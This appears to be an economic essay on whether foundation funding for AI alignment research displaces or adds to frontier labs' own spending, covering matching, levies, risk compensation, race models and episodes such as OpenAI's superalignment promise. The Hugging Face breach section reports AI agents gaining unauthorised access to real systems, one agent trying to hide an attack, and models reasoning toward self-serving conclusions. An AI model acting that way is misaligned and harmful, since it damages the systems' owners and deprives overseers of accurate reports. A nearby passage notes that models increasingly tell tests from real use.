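A match of this kind gives a lab a reason to move existing money out of its in-house alignment work and into the fund, if it wants as much alignment research as possible and is happy to have outsiders do it. A dollar given to the fund pays for two dollars of research, while a dollar spent in-house pays for one. The move has some value because outsiders may publish more than the lab would, but it shrinks the lab's own alignment team.

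#### Matching everything a lab spends

The problem disappears if the foundation matches all of a lab's alignment spending, wherever the research takes place. In the earlier example with two labs that care only about shared research, each spends 11.1 without outside money, for a total of 22.2. If a foundation matches every dollar, each lab's best choice satisfies

0.8/(100 − *g*) = 2 × 0.2/*G*, with *G* = 4*g*

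The factor of 2 reflects that each dollar a lab spends now buys two dollars of research. *G* is 4*g* because there are two labs and the foundation doubles what each one spends. The solution is again *g* = 11.1, so the labs spend what they did before, the foundation pays 22.2, and total spending doubles to 44.4.

If the foundation gave the same 22.2 without conditions, the labs would cut their own spending to a combined 2.5, and the total would rise only to 24.7. The match works so much better because the foundation's money arrives only if the labs spend theirs. (The labs' spending stays exactly the same because of the logarithms in the formula. With other assumptions, it could rise or fall.)

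Few funders could afford to match all of a lab's spending on alignment research. Anthropic alone may spend between $240 million and $1.7 billion a year on compute for this research, and matching that could use up everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Matching only the increase over the previous year would be cheaper, but fast-growing labs would collect money for growth they had already planned. A lab that spent $20 million last year and was going to spend $50 million this year would receive $30 million without changing its plans.

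As with filling gaps, a match also works only if the lab believes that the foundation won't pay for the research anyway.

#### Matches that funders already use

Matching is already common among philanthropic funders of AI safety. Many nonprofits don't want a single donor to provide most of their money. If a nonprofit accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, and receives $3 million from others, Good Ventures can give no more than $3 million. Each additional $1 from others lets Good Ventures give another $1. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls these arrangements implicit matches and also mentions occasional formal matches.

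Many of the groups that most need varied funding, such as evaluators and policy organisations, have the strongest reasons to refuse money from labs, although in principle a lab's dollar could have the same effect as another donor's. The extra dollar from Good Ventures may also come out of another grantee's funding instead of adding to the total.

### Conditions on grants

A funder can ask a lab for something other than money. For example, it could fund an outside study on the condition that the lab gives the researchers access to an unreleased model, assigns an engineer to help them and responds publicly to the results. The lab would then have costs that it would not have if the same researchers received an unconditional grant.

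A lab can refuse a grant's conditions, and a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter has little need for a $10 million study. Funders have more influence when they offer something a lab can't easily buy, such as a credible independent judgement of its safety practices. Smaller labs may accept stricter terms because the money and attention matter more to them. Conditions on ordinary grants are therefore likely to have the least effect on the leading labs, whose spending probably matters most.

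#### Rules against replacing existing money

Funders can also require recipients to add a grant to what they already spend. For example, Title I has given US school districts federal money for pupils in poor areas since 1965, and districts must use it to supplement state and local money, not replace it.

Such rules have not reliably prevented crowding out. In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), Nora Gordon studied the sudden changes in Title I grants that followed new census figures. School spending at first rose by about a dollar for each extra federal dollar, but within three years local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset much of the increase. In *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (2013), Cascio, Gordon and Reber studied the programme's first years in the South and found that only about half of each federal dollar became additional school spending.

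Because of the delay Gordon found, a lab could pass a compliance check at the end of the first year and still cut its own spending later. The first year's budget would have been set before the grant arrived, and the later cuts would look like ordinary budget decisions.

The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what a district would have spent without the grant. American law now relies partly on conditions that officials can check. Districts have to show that they divide state and local money among schools without regard to federal grants. They also risk losing some federal money if their own spending falls below 90 per cent of the previous year's.

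A rule that a lab must spend at least 90 per cent of what it spent on alignment the year before would barely constrain a growing lab. Suppose a lab spent $50 million on alignment last year, out of a research budget of $1 billion. If the research budget quadruples this year, alignment spending would otherwise rise with it to $200 million, but the rule would let the lab spend as little as $45 million. A rule that kept alignment at 5 per cent of the research budget would require the full $200 million, but the lab could meet it by calling more of its work alignment research.

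#### Disclosure

Any rule about a lab's total spending requires the lab to disclose that total. A funder could make regular disclosure a condition of working together, which would cost the lab far less than making a large gift. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check the figures if their agreements covered budgets.

Labs have reasons to resist disclosing how much compute they use for alignment. Anthropic, for example, considers information about compute commercially sensitive. Publishing only alignment's share of research compute, as the company did for safety work in one week of July, would reveal less than publishing the amounts.

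Disclosure could also change what labs spend even if no funder reacted to it. A lab that learns its rivals are spending heavily may cut back because those rivals are already producing the shared research. Or it may spend more to avoid being last on a public list. An increase is more likely if customers, employees and governments pay attention to the figures.

### Levies, spending floors and insurance

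Governments can make labs fund research whether or not the labs want it. The simplest way is a levy that goes into a shared research fund, but labs can respond by cutting their voluntary spending. In the earlier example of two labs with budgets of 120 and 80, the larger spends 24 on research and the smaller spends nothing. A levy of 4.5 on each raises 9 for the shared fund. The larger lab then cuts its own research spending by 8.1, partly because it has paid the levy and partly because its rival is now paying too. Total research spending, including the fund, rises by only 0.9.

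A spending floor avoids this by requiring each lab to spend at least a set amount on alignment research or pay the difference into the shared fund. In the example with two equal labs, a floor of 20 each raises the total from 22.2 to 40. If a foundation then adds 9, the labs would like to cut their spending but can't, so the total rises by the full 9, to 49. A floor below what labs already spend would have no effect until outside money led them to cut their spending to that level.

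To set a real floor on labs' alignment work, a government would have to decide what counts as alignment research and how to treat companies of very different sizes. A floor set as a percentage of research compute would grow with the lab, but it could also lead the lab to meet its quota with large, easily designed experiments that use many chips and produce little knowledge.

Labs already pool some money voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading labs, is co-funding a wet-lab study (one that uses real biological materials) with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. Pooling helps because each lab can make its contribution depend on the others', so none has to pay alone for research they will all use. Like the biosecurity laboratory, the study is about misuse, not alignment.

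Compulsory insurance would work less directly. If labs had to insure against damage caused by their models, insurers could charge less to those with better safeguards, and a lab would pay for alignment research that cut its premium by more than the research cost. Outside research could still displace the lab's own if insurers gave the same discount to labs that used a free method. Insurers would also have a reason to fund shared research, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. American car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

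Insurance gives labs little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. An insurer that can pay at most $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one, so its premiums will not reflect the difference. Alignment research aimed at preventing the larger accident would need a levy, a spending floor or outside money.

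## Can outside safety research lead labs to take more risk?

Outside safety research can lead labs to take more risk in three ways. A lab may spend the money it saves on making its AI systems more powerful. It may release more powerful systems because it believes they have become safer. And if AI systems fail less often in public, governments may put less pressure on all labs. In most of the models below, these reactions cancel only part of the benefit of the research. But they can cancel all of it, or even outweigh it, if labs are holding back powerful systems mainly because the systems are dangerous.

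### Savings that go to capabilities

Suppose a foundation grants *F* for safety research, the crowd-out rate is *c*, and labs spend a share *k* of their savings on capabilities. Spending on safety research then rises by *F*(1 − *c*), and spending on capability research rises by *Fck*. The table shows the results for a grant of $100 million, using the crowd-out rates from the earlier two-lab example with a private return (23 per cent) and without one (89 per cent).

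| Crowd-out rate | Gain for safety | Gain for capabilities if *k* = 1 | Gain for capabilities if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | $77 million | $23 million | $11.5 million |
| 89% | $11 million | $89 million | $44.5 million |

Labs may cut their own safety spending by a fraction *c* of each outside dollar given to safety research, and spend a fraction *k* of those savings on capabilities. Capabilities spending then rises by more than total safety spending if *c* is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50 per cent when labs spend all their savings on capabilities and 67 per cent when they spend half.

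Even the largest of these gains is small for a leading lab. Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so $89 million would last 20 hours at that rate. If all of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 had the same effect, and Anthropic alone received the savings, they would cover about eight days. Because Anthropic's spending is growing so fast, the savings would let it reach any given level of spending only about six days sooner.

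The grant also makes a bigger proportional difference to safety research than to capability research, because labs spend much less on safety. At a lab that puts 6 per cent of its research compute into safety, the ratio of safety to capability research (counting the outside work) falls only if the crowd-out rate is above 94 per cent.

*k* depends on what limits the lab. If investors already fund every capability project that is worth its cost, a lab that saves $10 million on safety can raise $10 million less, so *k* is close to zero. But when chips are scarce and the safety team gives some up, the lab will probably use them for something else.

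### Where the freed compute goes

Gan's earlier model can illustrate how much that other use matters. Its reference lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent probability of losing control of AI on the way. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not a forecast.

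In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the reference lab's learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

Gan does not consider outside research, but it is easy to add. Suppose outsiders give the lab, for free, the knowledge that it now gets from the last 2 of its 5 percentage points of safety compute. The model's equations then give these results:

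| Lab's response | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside research to respond to | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Keeps its own safety research | 50% | 5% | 45% | 69.6% |
| Moves 2 points to customers | 50% | 3% | 47% | 75.0% |
| Moves 2 points to capability research | 52% | 3% | 45% | 75.5% |

If the lab gives the compute to customers, its safety knowledge and pace don't change, so the risk stays the same. If it gives the compute to capability research, it finishes about a week earlier and has less time to learn before the most dangerous stages, so the outside research has made a catastrophe slightly more likely.

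However, most of the loss comes from the cut in safety research. The cut forgoes a 5.4-point reduction in risk, while moving the compute to capabilities adds only 0.5 points. A funder with some influence over a lab would therefore do better to ask it to keep up its safety research than to ask where the freed compute goes.

The extra half point also depends on how well safety research works. At one allocation Gan tested, faster capability research reduced the risk if safety research was less than about a sixth as productive as in the main scenario. Researchers would then learn little from the extra time that slower progress gives them, so going slowly would mostly prolong the period with dangerous systems.

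Gan asks the reverse question, which is where a lab should find extra compute for safety. When safety gets about 15 per cent of compute, moving another percentage point to it from capability research reduces the danger 25 per cent more than moving a point from serving customers. But it also hurts customers more, because they get better models later. In the main scenario, the extra compute should come only from serving customers if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of the lab's compute once capability research is finished. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

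That threshold changes with the share of compute that research already uses. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that at a share that high, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

The same accounts suggest that freed compute would go first to capability research. Anthropic says that it runs its compute as a single pool and that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company values extra research compute more than the revenue it would earn by selling that compute to customers. Selling it would also carry some risk, because the lab can spend the revenue on more chips. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the total stock of compute grows at a fixed rate.

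### Safer systems and bolder use

People often behave less carefully when something becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* also cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After the series required head-and-neck restraints, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose.

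The restraints clearly helped the drivers, so the compensation was only partial. Many studies of other safety measures have found little or no compensation, but people may take years to change their habits, and a short study would miss that.

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) uses a simple model to show that compensation can also be more than complete. The model assumes that the lab does no safety research of its own, so there is none to crowd out. Outsiders first do an amount *S* of safety work. The lab then chooses *C*, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). The lab's pay-off is zero if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *v* if there isn't, where *v* is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe.

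The lab therefore maximises (*C* + *v*)·e^(−*C*/*S*), and its best choice is *C* = *S* − *v*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *v*. Once *S* exceeds *v*, each extra unit of safety work leads the lab to add one unit of capability. In reality, capability beyond some limit would bring the lab no further benefit. The table assumes that *v* is 10 and this limit is 40.

| Outside safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Probability of avoiding catastrophe |
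|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 40 | 45% |
| 100 | 40 | 67% |
| 400 | 40 | 90% |

Safety work at first makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the lab to deploy a system it would otherwise have kept back. Once the lab has reached its limit, more safety work only reduces the risk. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. After flying became common, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash.

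The lab may also take more risk because it overestimates outside work. At *S* = 20, if it thinks outsiders have done twice as much useful work as they have, it chooses a capability of 30 instead of 10, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 to 22 per cent. Funders can guard against this by paying for tests that show a lab how dangerous its models still are.

The model's relevance to alignment research depends on how much labs are holding back now. One reader objected that labs are going almost as fast as they can, so safety research could not make them much less cautious. Trammell agreed that this is probably true today but expects it to change, since future systems may offer enormous benefits along with large risks. Anthropic, though, told investors that it has already delayed releases and limited early access to models so that its safety measures could keep up. Outside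 research that sped up those measures could also speed up the releases.

Trammell suggests that something like this has happened before. Training with human feedback made models more reliable and may have made labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

### When developers compete

A lab with rivals has another reason to turn extra safety into speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who are racing to build a powerful but dangerous system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ), which determine two results:

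*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

Here *p* is the developer's performance, and its chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The "safety tax", *θ*, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, there is no prize and every developer suffers a loss.

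If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely when it is smaller. For example, suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and that a developer whose odds of avoiding a disaster are 4:1 starts using four times as much compute for each purpose. Its odds fall to 2:1 if *θ* is 2, and rise to about 5.7:1 if *θ* is 0.5.

The effect of helping only some developers is less simple:

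| Who gets cheaper compute | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| One developer, with a small subsidy | Can lower it |
| One developer, with a subsidy so large that rivals cannot compete | Raises it towards certainty, because the developer no longer needs to race |
| The developer that is better at producing performance | Better than helping its rival if the safety tax is high, but no subsidy may be better still |
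| The developer that believes safety is much harder to achieve | Better than helping its rival, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| A developer that is only slightly more cautious | Often lowers it |

Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many different values, so the results have not been proved in general. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that the prize does not depend on the winner's performance. A leading lab's compute budget is far too large for a foundation to subsidise on that scale, so the results for small subsidies are the ones that apply to computing credits and other help that a lab can use for either purpose.

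A small subsidy can backfire because the rivals cut corners to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this part of the argument. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies, though, and a lab's managers have more to lose.

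In this model, a published safety method that every developer can use raises *A*. Most outside alignment research is closer to this than to a subsidy for compute. Suppose two identical developers each have odds of 4 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, with *α* and *β* at 0.5, *θ* at 1 and no cost of a disaster beyond the lost prize. If outside research doubled *A* and neither changed its spending, the odds would rise to 8 to 1 and the chance of a disaster would fall from 36 to 21 per cent. But solving the equations shows that each would spend 38 per cent more on performance and 19 per cent less on safety, so the chance of a disaster would fall only to 26 per cent, cancelling about a third of the benefit.

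*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs and finds a similar result. Each lab gains by finishing ahead of the others but takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates. When a rule raises every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving no compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if capability research had stayed at 50 per cent of compute, so the extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

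Outside research that added the same knowledge would not use the labs' chips, so the labs could race even faster. But if they raised capability research to 95 per cent of their compute, the most the model allows, the probability of catastrophe would still be only about 58 per cent.

Both race models assume that safety research works well and that labs know how well it works. So they show that competition alone does not necessarily undo the benefit of good research, but we can learn little from them about research that labs overrate.

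### Fewer visible failures

Some writers on AI safety argue that public pressure for safety rises and falls with visible AI failures. After such failures, companies, governments and the public become more aware of the danger and put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort declines. It settles at a level that seems adequate given the failures people can see, but that may be far too low for hidden dangers. If outside research prevents visible failures, it replaces effort that those failures would have prompted.

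This could happen even if no lab knew about the research. Suppose AI systems would cause 100 visible failures a year without any safety work, and each unit of work prevents one. Labs and regulators do three units of work for each failure that still occurs, so failures settle at 25 a year and safety work at 75 units. If a foundation then pays for 20 units, failures fall to 20 and labs and regulators do only 60 units. The foundation's 20 units have displaced 15, a crowd-out rate of 75 per cent, and total safety work has risen by only 5.

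The foundation's work would add nothing only if the public tolerated exactly 25 failures and relaxed as soon as the number dropped below that. Real public responses are slower and more erratic. One serious accident can lead to years of regulation, while many small ones may lead to nothing.

In a stronger version of the argument, preventing visible failures is slightly harmful. If early systems can cause only limited damage, but later ones could do irreparable harm without warning, then early failures would be the last chance to persuade governments to act, perhaps through a treaty.

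One objection is that failures are certain to harm people who never agreed to it, while the benefit depends on a chain of political events. Nobody can ensure that a failure is bad enough to alarm governments but no worse.

The response to those events may also go wrong. Labs do respond to failures, as OpenAI did after its models attacked Hugging Face, but a government acting in haste may regulate to prevent the last accident and ignore a different danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. A government with evidence from a visible failure still needs a good policy. Supporters of the argument partly accept this, and want more money for policy groups that would have plans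 ready when a failure occurs.

Visible failures are also becoming a poorer guide to the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. This partly supports the thermostat argument, because research that only hides the signs of a problem would make people too confident. But it also makes waiting for failures an unreliable way to learn about the worst risks.

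The argument doesn't apply equally to all outside research. Theory meant for much more capable systems has little effect on how often today's models fail, so it doesn't change public pressure on labs. Research that demonstrates deception or other misbehaviour under controlled conditions can even increase that pressure by giving governments a warning before anyone has been hurt.

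## Do the labs' own records show crowding out?

The labs' public records do not show whether outside money has lowered or raised their spending on alignment research. Outside funding has changed sharply several times since 2017, but other factors were also changing the labs' budgets each time, and the available measures of their alignment work are poor. For now, the most practical test would be to compare the labs' papers across research areas that gained different amounts of outside money.

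### What a test needs

Testing for crowding out requires a change in outside funding that had nothing to do with the labs' needs or finances. Suppose a donor with no ties to AI dies and leaves $500 million to nonprofits that study interpretability. If the labs then do less interpretability research than they otherwise would have, the bequest is a likely cause. But if a foundation gives $500 million because it sees the labs neglecting interpretability, the labs' low spending caused the grant.

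The test also needs a measure of the labs' work, taken the same way before and after the change, and a comparison, such as their work in another area. If the labs' interpretability research grew by 20 per cent after the bequest while their robustness research grew by 50 per cent, crowding out would be a reasonable explanation. If both grew by 50 per cent, the bequest probably made little difference.

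### Compute, staff and papers

Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But the company also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't reflect the total effort (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A lab could, for example, double its number of theorists without changing that share.

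Regular, audited figures would be more useful than one company's estimate for one week. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for disclosures much like those Larsen and Dean proposed. Auditors would have to make sure that a lab has no chips they don't know about. Lifland wants these reports as a first step towards slowing AI development, but they would also provide the before-and-after figures needed to test for crowding out.

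The reports would be less useful if they grouped safety research with capability research. Westover and Sheffield treat narrow safety work as a separate category, but suggest dropping this exception if it proves too hard to enforce.

Staff numbers reflect theoretical work better than compute does, but they are becoming a less reliable measure of output. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An alignment team that has stayed the same size may therefore be doing much more research than it did a year ago.

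Of the labs' records, their publications go back furthest. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify each as safety work or not by its title. Up to 2025, safety's share of these publications fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

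Outside funding grew over much of the same period, so Anthropic's figures look like crowding out and OpenAI's look like crowding in. Both patterns have simpler explanations. Readers pointed out that Finke had missed posts on a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, and that labs rarely publish work that improves their best models. If a lab produces ten items on safety and ten on other subjects but withholds five of the others, safety's share of its publications rises from 50 to 67 per cent although the research hasn't changed. Finke also acknowledges that the analysis gives every item the same weight and that the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do.

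### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, a large sum for a lab that spent roughly $30 million in total that year. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, also joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money.

The grant may have paid for research that OpenAI would not otherwise have done, since the lab depended on donations at the time. But OpenAI could also have used the grant to free other donations for capability research. Total spending would rise by the amount of the grant in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

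The grant also can't be used to test for crowding out, because Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI for its work and potential importance, and the same qualities attracted other donors and, later, investors.

A board seat could in principle crowd in safety spending by giving the funder a say in the lab's budget. The record suggests that Karnofsky's influence had limits. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about OpenAI's move to a company with capped profits. Karnofsky objected that the plan seriously undervalued the nonprofit, but it went ahead. (Notes from the time have him voting against it, while OpenAI's minutes record an abstention.)

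This episode is a poor guide to grants made today. A grant that covers a third of a small nonprofit's budget can change what the nonprofit does, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. Even Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is about 0.1 per cent of that.

### The loss of FTX money, 2022

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 comes closer to a natural experiment. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund started that February, had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety, by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others worried they would have to return money they had already spent.

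FTX failed for reasons unrelated to alignment research. If outside money had been displacing the labs' own, the sudden loss of FTX's money should have led them to spend more. The labs did pay for more outside research about a year later. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, announced a fund of just over $10 million for AI safety research. In December OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt provided part of the money.

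It would be a mistake to conclude that the labs were filling the gap, for three reasons:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Its success brought the labs customers, investors and public attention, all of which gave them reasons to spend more on safety.
- FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic earlier that year. The collapse therefore affected one of the labs directly, and its alignment budget might have changed even if no nonprofit had lost a grant.
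- The Future Fund had existed for only nine months. Labs had little time to cut their own research in response to its grants, so they may have had no cuts to reverse.

Other philanthropists also replaced some of the lost money, so outside funding fell by less than the Future Fund had committed. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited applications from groups that had relied on FTX.

Comparing research areas would make better use of this episode. ChatGPT gave labs a reason to spend more on almost everything, but FTX money had mattered more in some areas than in others. If the labs' research grew fastest in the areas that lost the most FTX money, that would be evidence that they had filled the gap. The comparison would still mislead if ChatGPT also made those areas more valuable to the labs.

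### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise, 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other jobs.

Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work and reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips.

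OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping it. The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the last year. Each reading applies the percentage to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, which soon became a small part of its total. The table shows what each reading implies if the company's compute triples every year.

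| Year | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of all compute | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Third | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

So OpenAI could keep its promise in any of these senses and still devote less than 1 per cent of its compute to the work in the fourth year. A researcher who used the announcement to measure lab spending would record a huge increase in 2023 that did not happen.

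OpenAI's reported 1 to 2 per cent is hard to compare with Anthropic's 6 per cent for 2026, because OpenAI's figure is one team's share of all compute, while Anthropic's is the share of research compute for all safety work. Research took 71 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If it took the same share of the company's compute, the team had about 1.4 to 2.8 per cent of research compute, and OpenAI's other safety work would add to that.

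People have attributed the shortage to causes within OpenAI. Researchers on the team believed that the company was saving its best chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When the team's co-leader Jan Leike complained, the chief technology officer replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which left the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, without influence. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Outside grants don't appear in any of these accounts, but managers could have taken outside research into account without telling the team.

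Leike also called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". If a lab funds alignment research partly to keep researchers who care about it, outside money could increase the lab's spending, because a lab whose alignment staff can easily get funding for their own organisation has to offer them more compute or more freedom. The superalignment case suggests this effect is limited, because a promise of compute helped keep people at OpenAI for a while even though most of the compute never arrived.

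### The growth in grants since 2024

Coefficient Giving has increased its AI safety funding sixfold since 2024, a much larger change than the loss of FTX's grants. The labs' total spending has also risen steeply, but both would probably have risen even if neither had affected the other.

Coefficient Giving says it is moving faster partly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. It cites rapid progress in model capabilities, AI systems that write software with little help, and the frontier companies' unprecedented revenue growth. All three also give labs a reason to do more alignment research, and higher revenue helps them pay for it.

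Suppose outside funding rises by $832 million, from $168 million to $1 billion, while a group of labs raises its alignment spending from $100 million to $600 million. If growing revenue and alarm would have raised the labs' spending to $800 million without the new grants, the grants displaced $200 million, a crowd-out rate of 24 per cent. Someone looking only at the spending totals would see strong crowding in, because the labs added 60 cents for each additional outside dollar.

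Rising share prices also increase both kinds of funding, and the design of Anthropic's charitable fund strengthens the link. The fund would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board can add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. A rise to $1.5 trillion could more than double the fund, to 7 per cent of the shares, or $105 billion.

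A fall in one lab's share price might offer a test of crowding out. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. That fall could reduce what Anthropic's shareholders give away. An economist might then check whether a different lab, such as Google DeepMind, did more alignment research to make up for the lost grants. This would work only if Anthropic's shares fell for reasons specific to the company, because bad news for the whole industry would affect DeepMind's budget too.

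### The Hugging Face breach, 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent tried to hide, suddenly increased the demand for safety. OpenAI then had strong reasons to spend more on alignment, whatever foundations were doing.

Anthropic had a similar shock. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which the company reported on 30 July. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a fourth case, from its own testing, on 4 August. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned towards conclusions that suited them, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

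The labs' responses went well beyond alignment research:

| Response | What it involves | Is it alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August plan | Faster work on alignment, plus stronger monitoring and security | Partly |
| OpenAI's slower model development, also from August | Time to overhaul its research and training systems | Not by itself |
| OpenAI's $1 billion commitment in September | Subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for organisations that protect critical services | No |
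| Anthropic's August changes | Fixes for the security and alignment problems behind its own incidents | Partly |

The $1 billion is the most prominent figure and the easiest to mistake for spending on alignment research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme will first serve American organisations such as water utilities, electric grid operators and community banks. It may well protect them from attacks, but it doesn't fund research into why models break their rules. Like the credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab, the programme may cost OpenAI much less than its stated value.

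Counting the $1 billion programme as alignment spending would badly distort the result. The sum is almost three times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025, so including it could easily make it look as if a rise in grants had crowded in a great deal of lab money.

The slowdown also makes compute shares harder to interpret, because safety's share can rise without safety research getting any more compute. If a lab uses 6 units of research compute for safety and 94 for capabilities, and then cuts capability research to 74, safety's share rises from 6 to 7.5 per cent. Anthropic likewise expects its published figures to shift if the labs agree to slow down together.

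Outside funding rose at almost the same time. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, the month after the breach, although it had probably been considering many of those grants for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation of the breach, and Redwood is among the groups whose funding has grown most. Such an investigation can give a lab more to do, because it may uncover faults that only the lab can fix.

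The breach may show how labs respond to an alarming failure, but not to grants. It also makes the effects of the late-2026 grants harder to study, because any change in the labs' research after July could be a delayed reaction to the summer's incidents.

### What labs say about outside research

If a lab said it had cut or added alignment work because of outside funding, that would be useful evidence, but it would need careful reading. A company has little to gain from admitting that it spends less on safety because a charity is paying. It has more reason to describe outside research as a complement to its own, as OpenAI did when it gave money to the Alignment Project.

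When Anthropic announced the charitable fund, it said it keeps safety research, including interpretability, inside the company because the work has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". It did not say in the announcement how much of this research it would do if outsiders did more.

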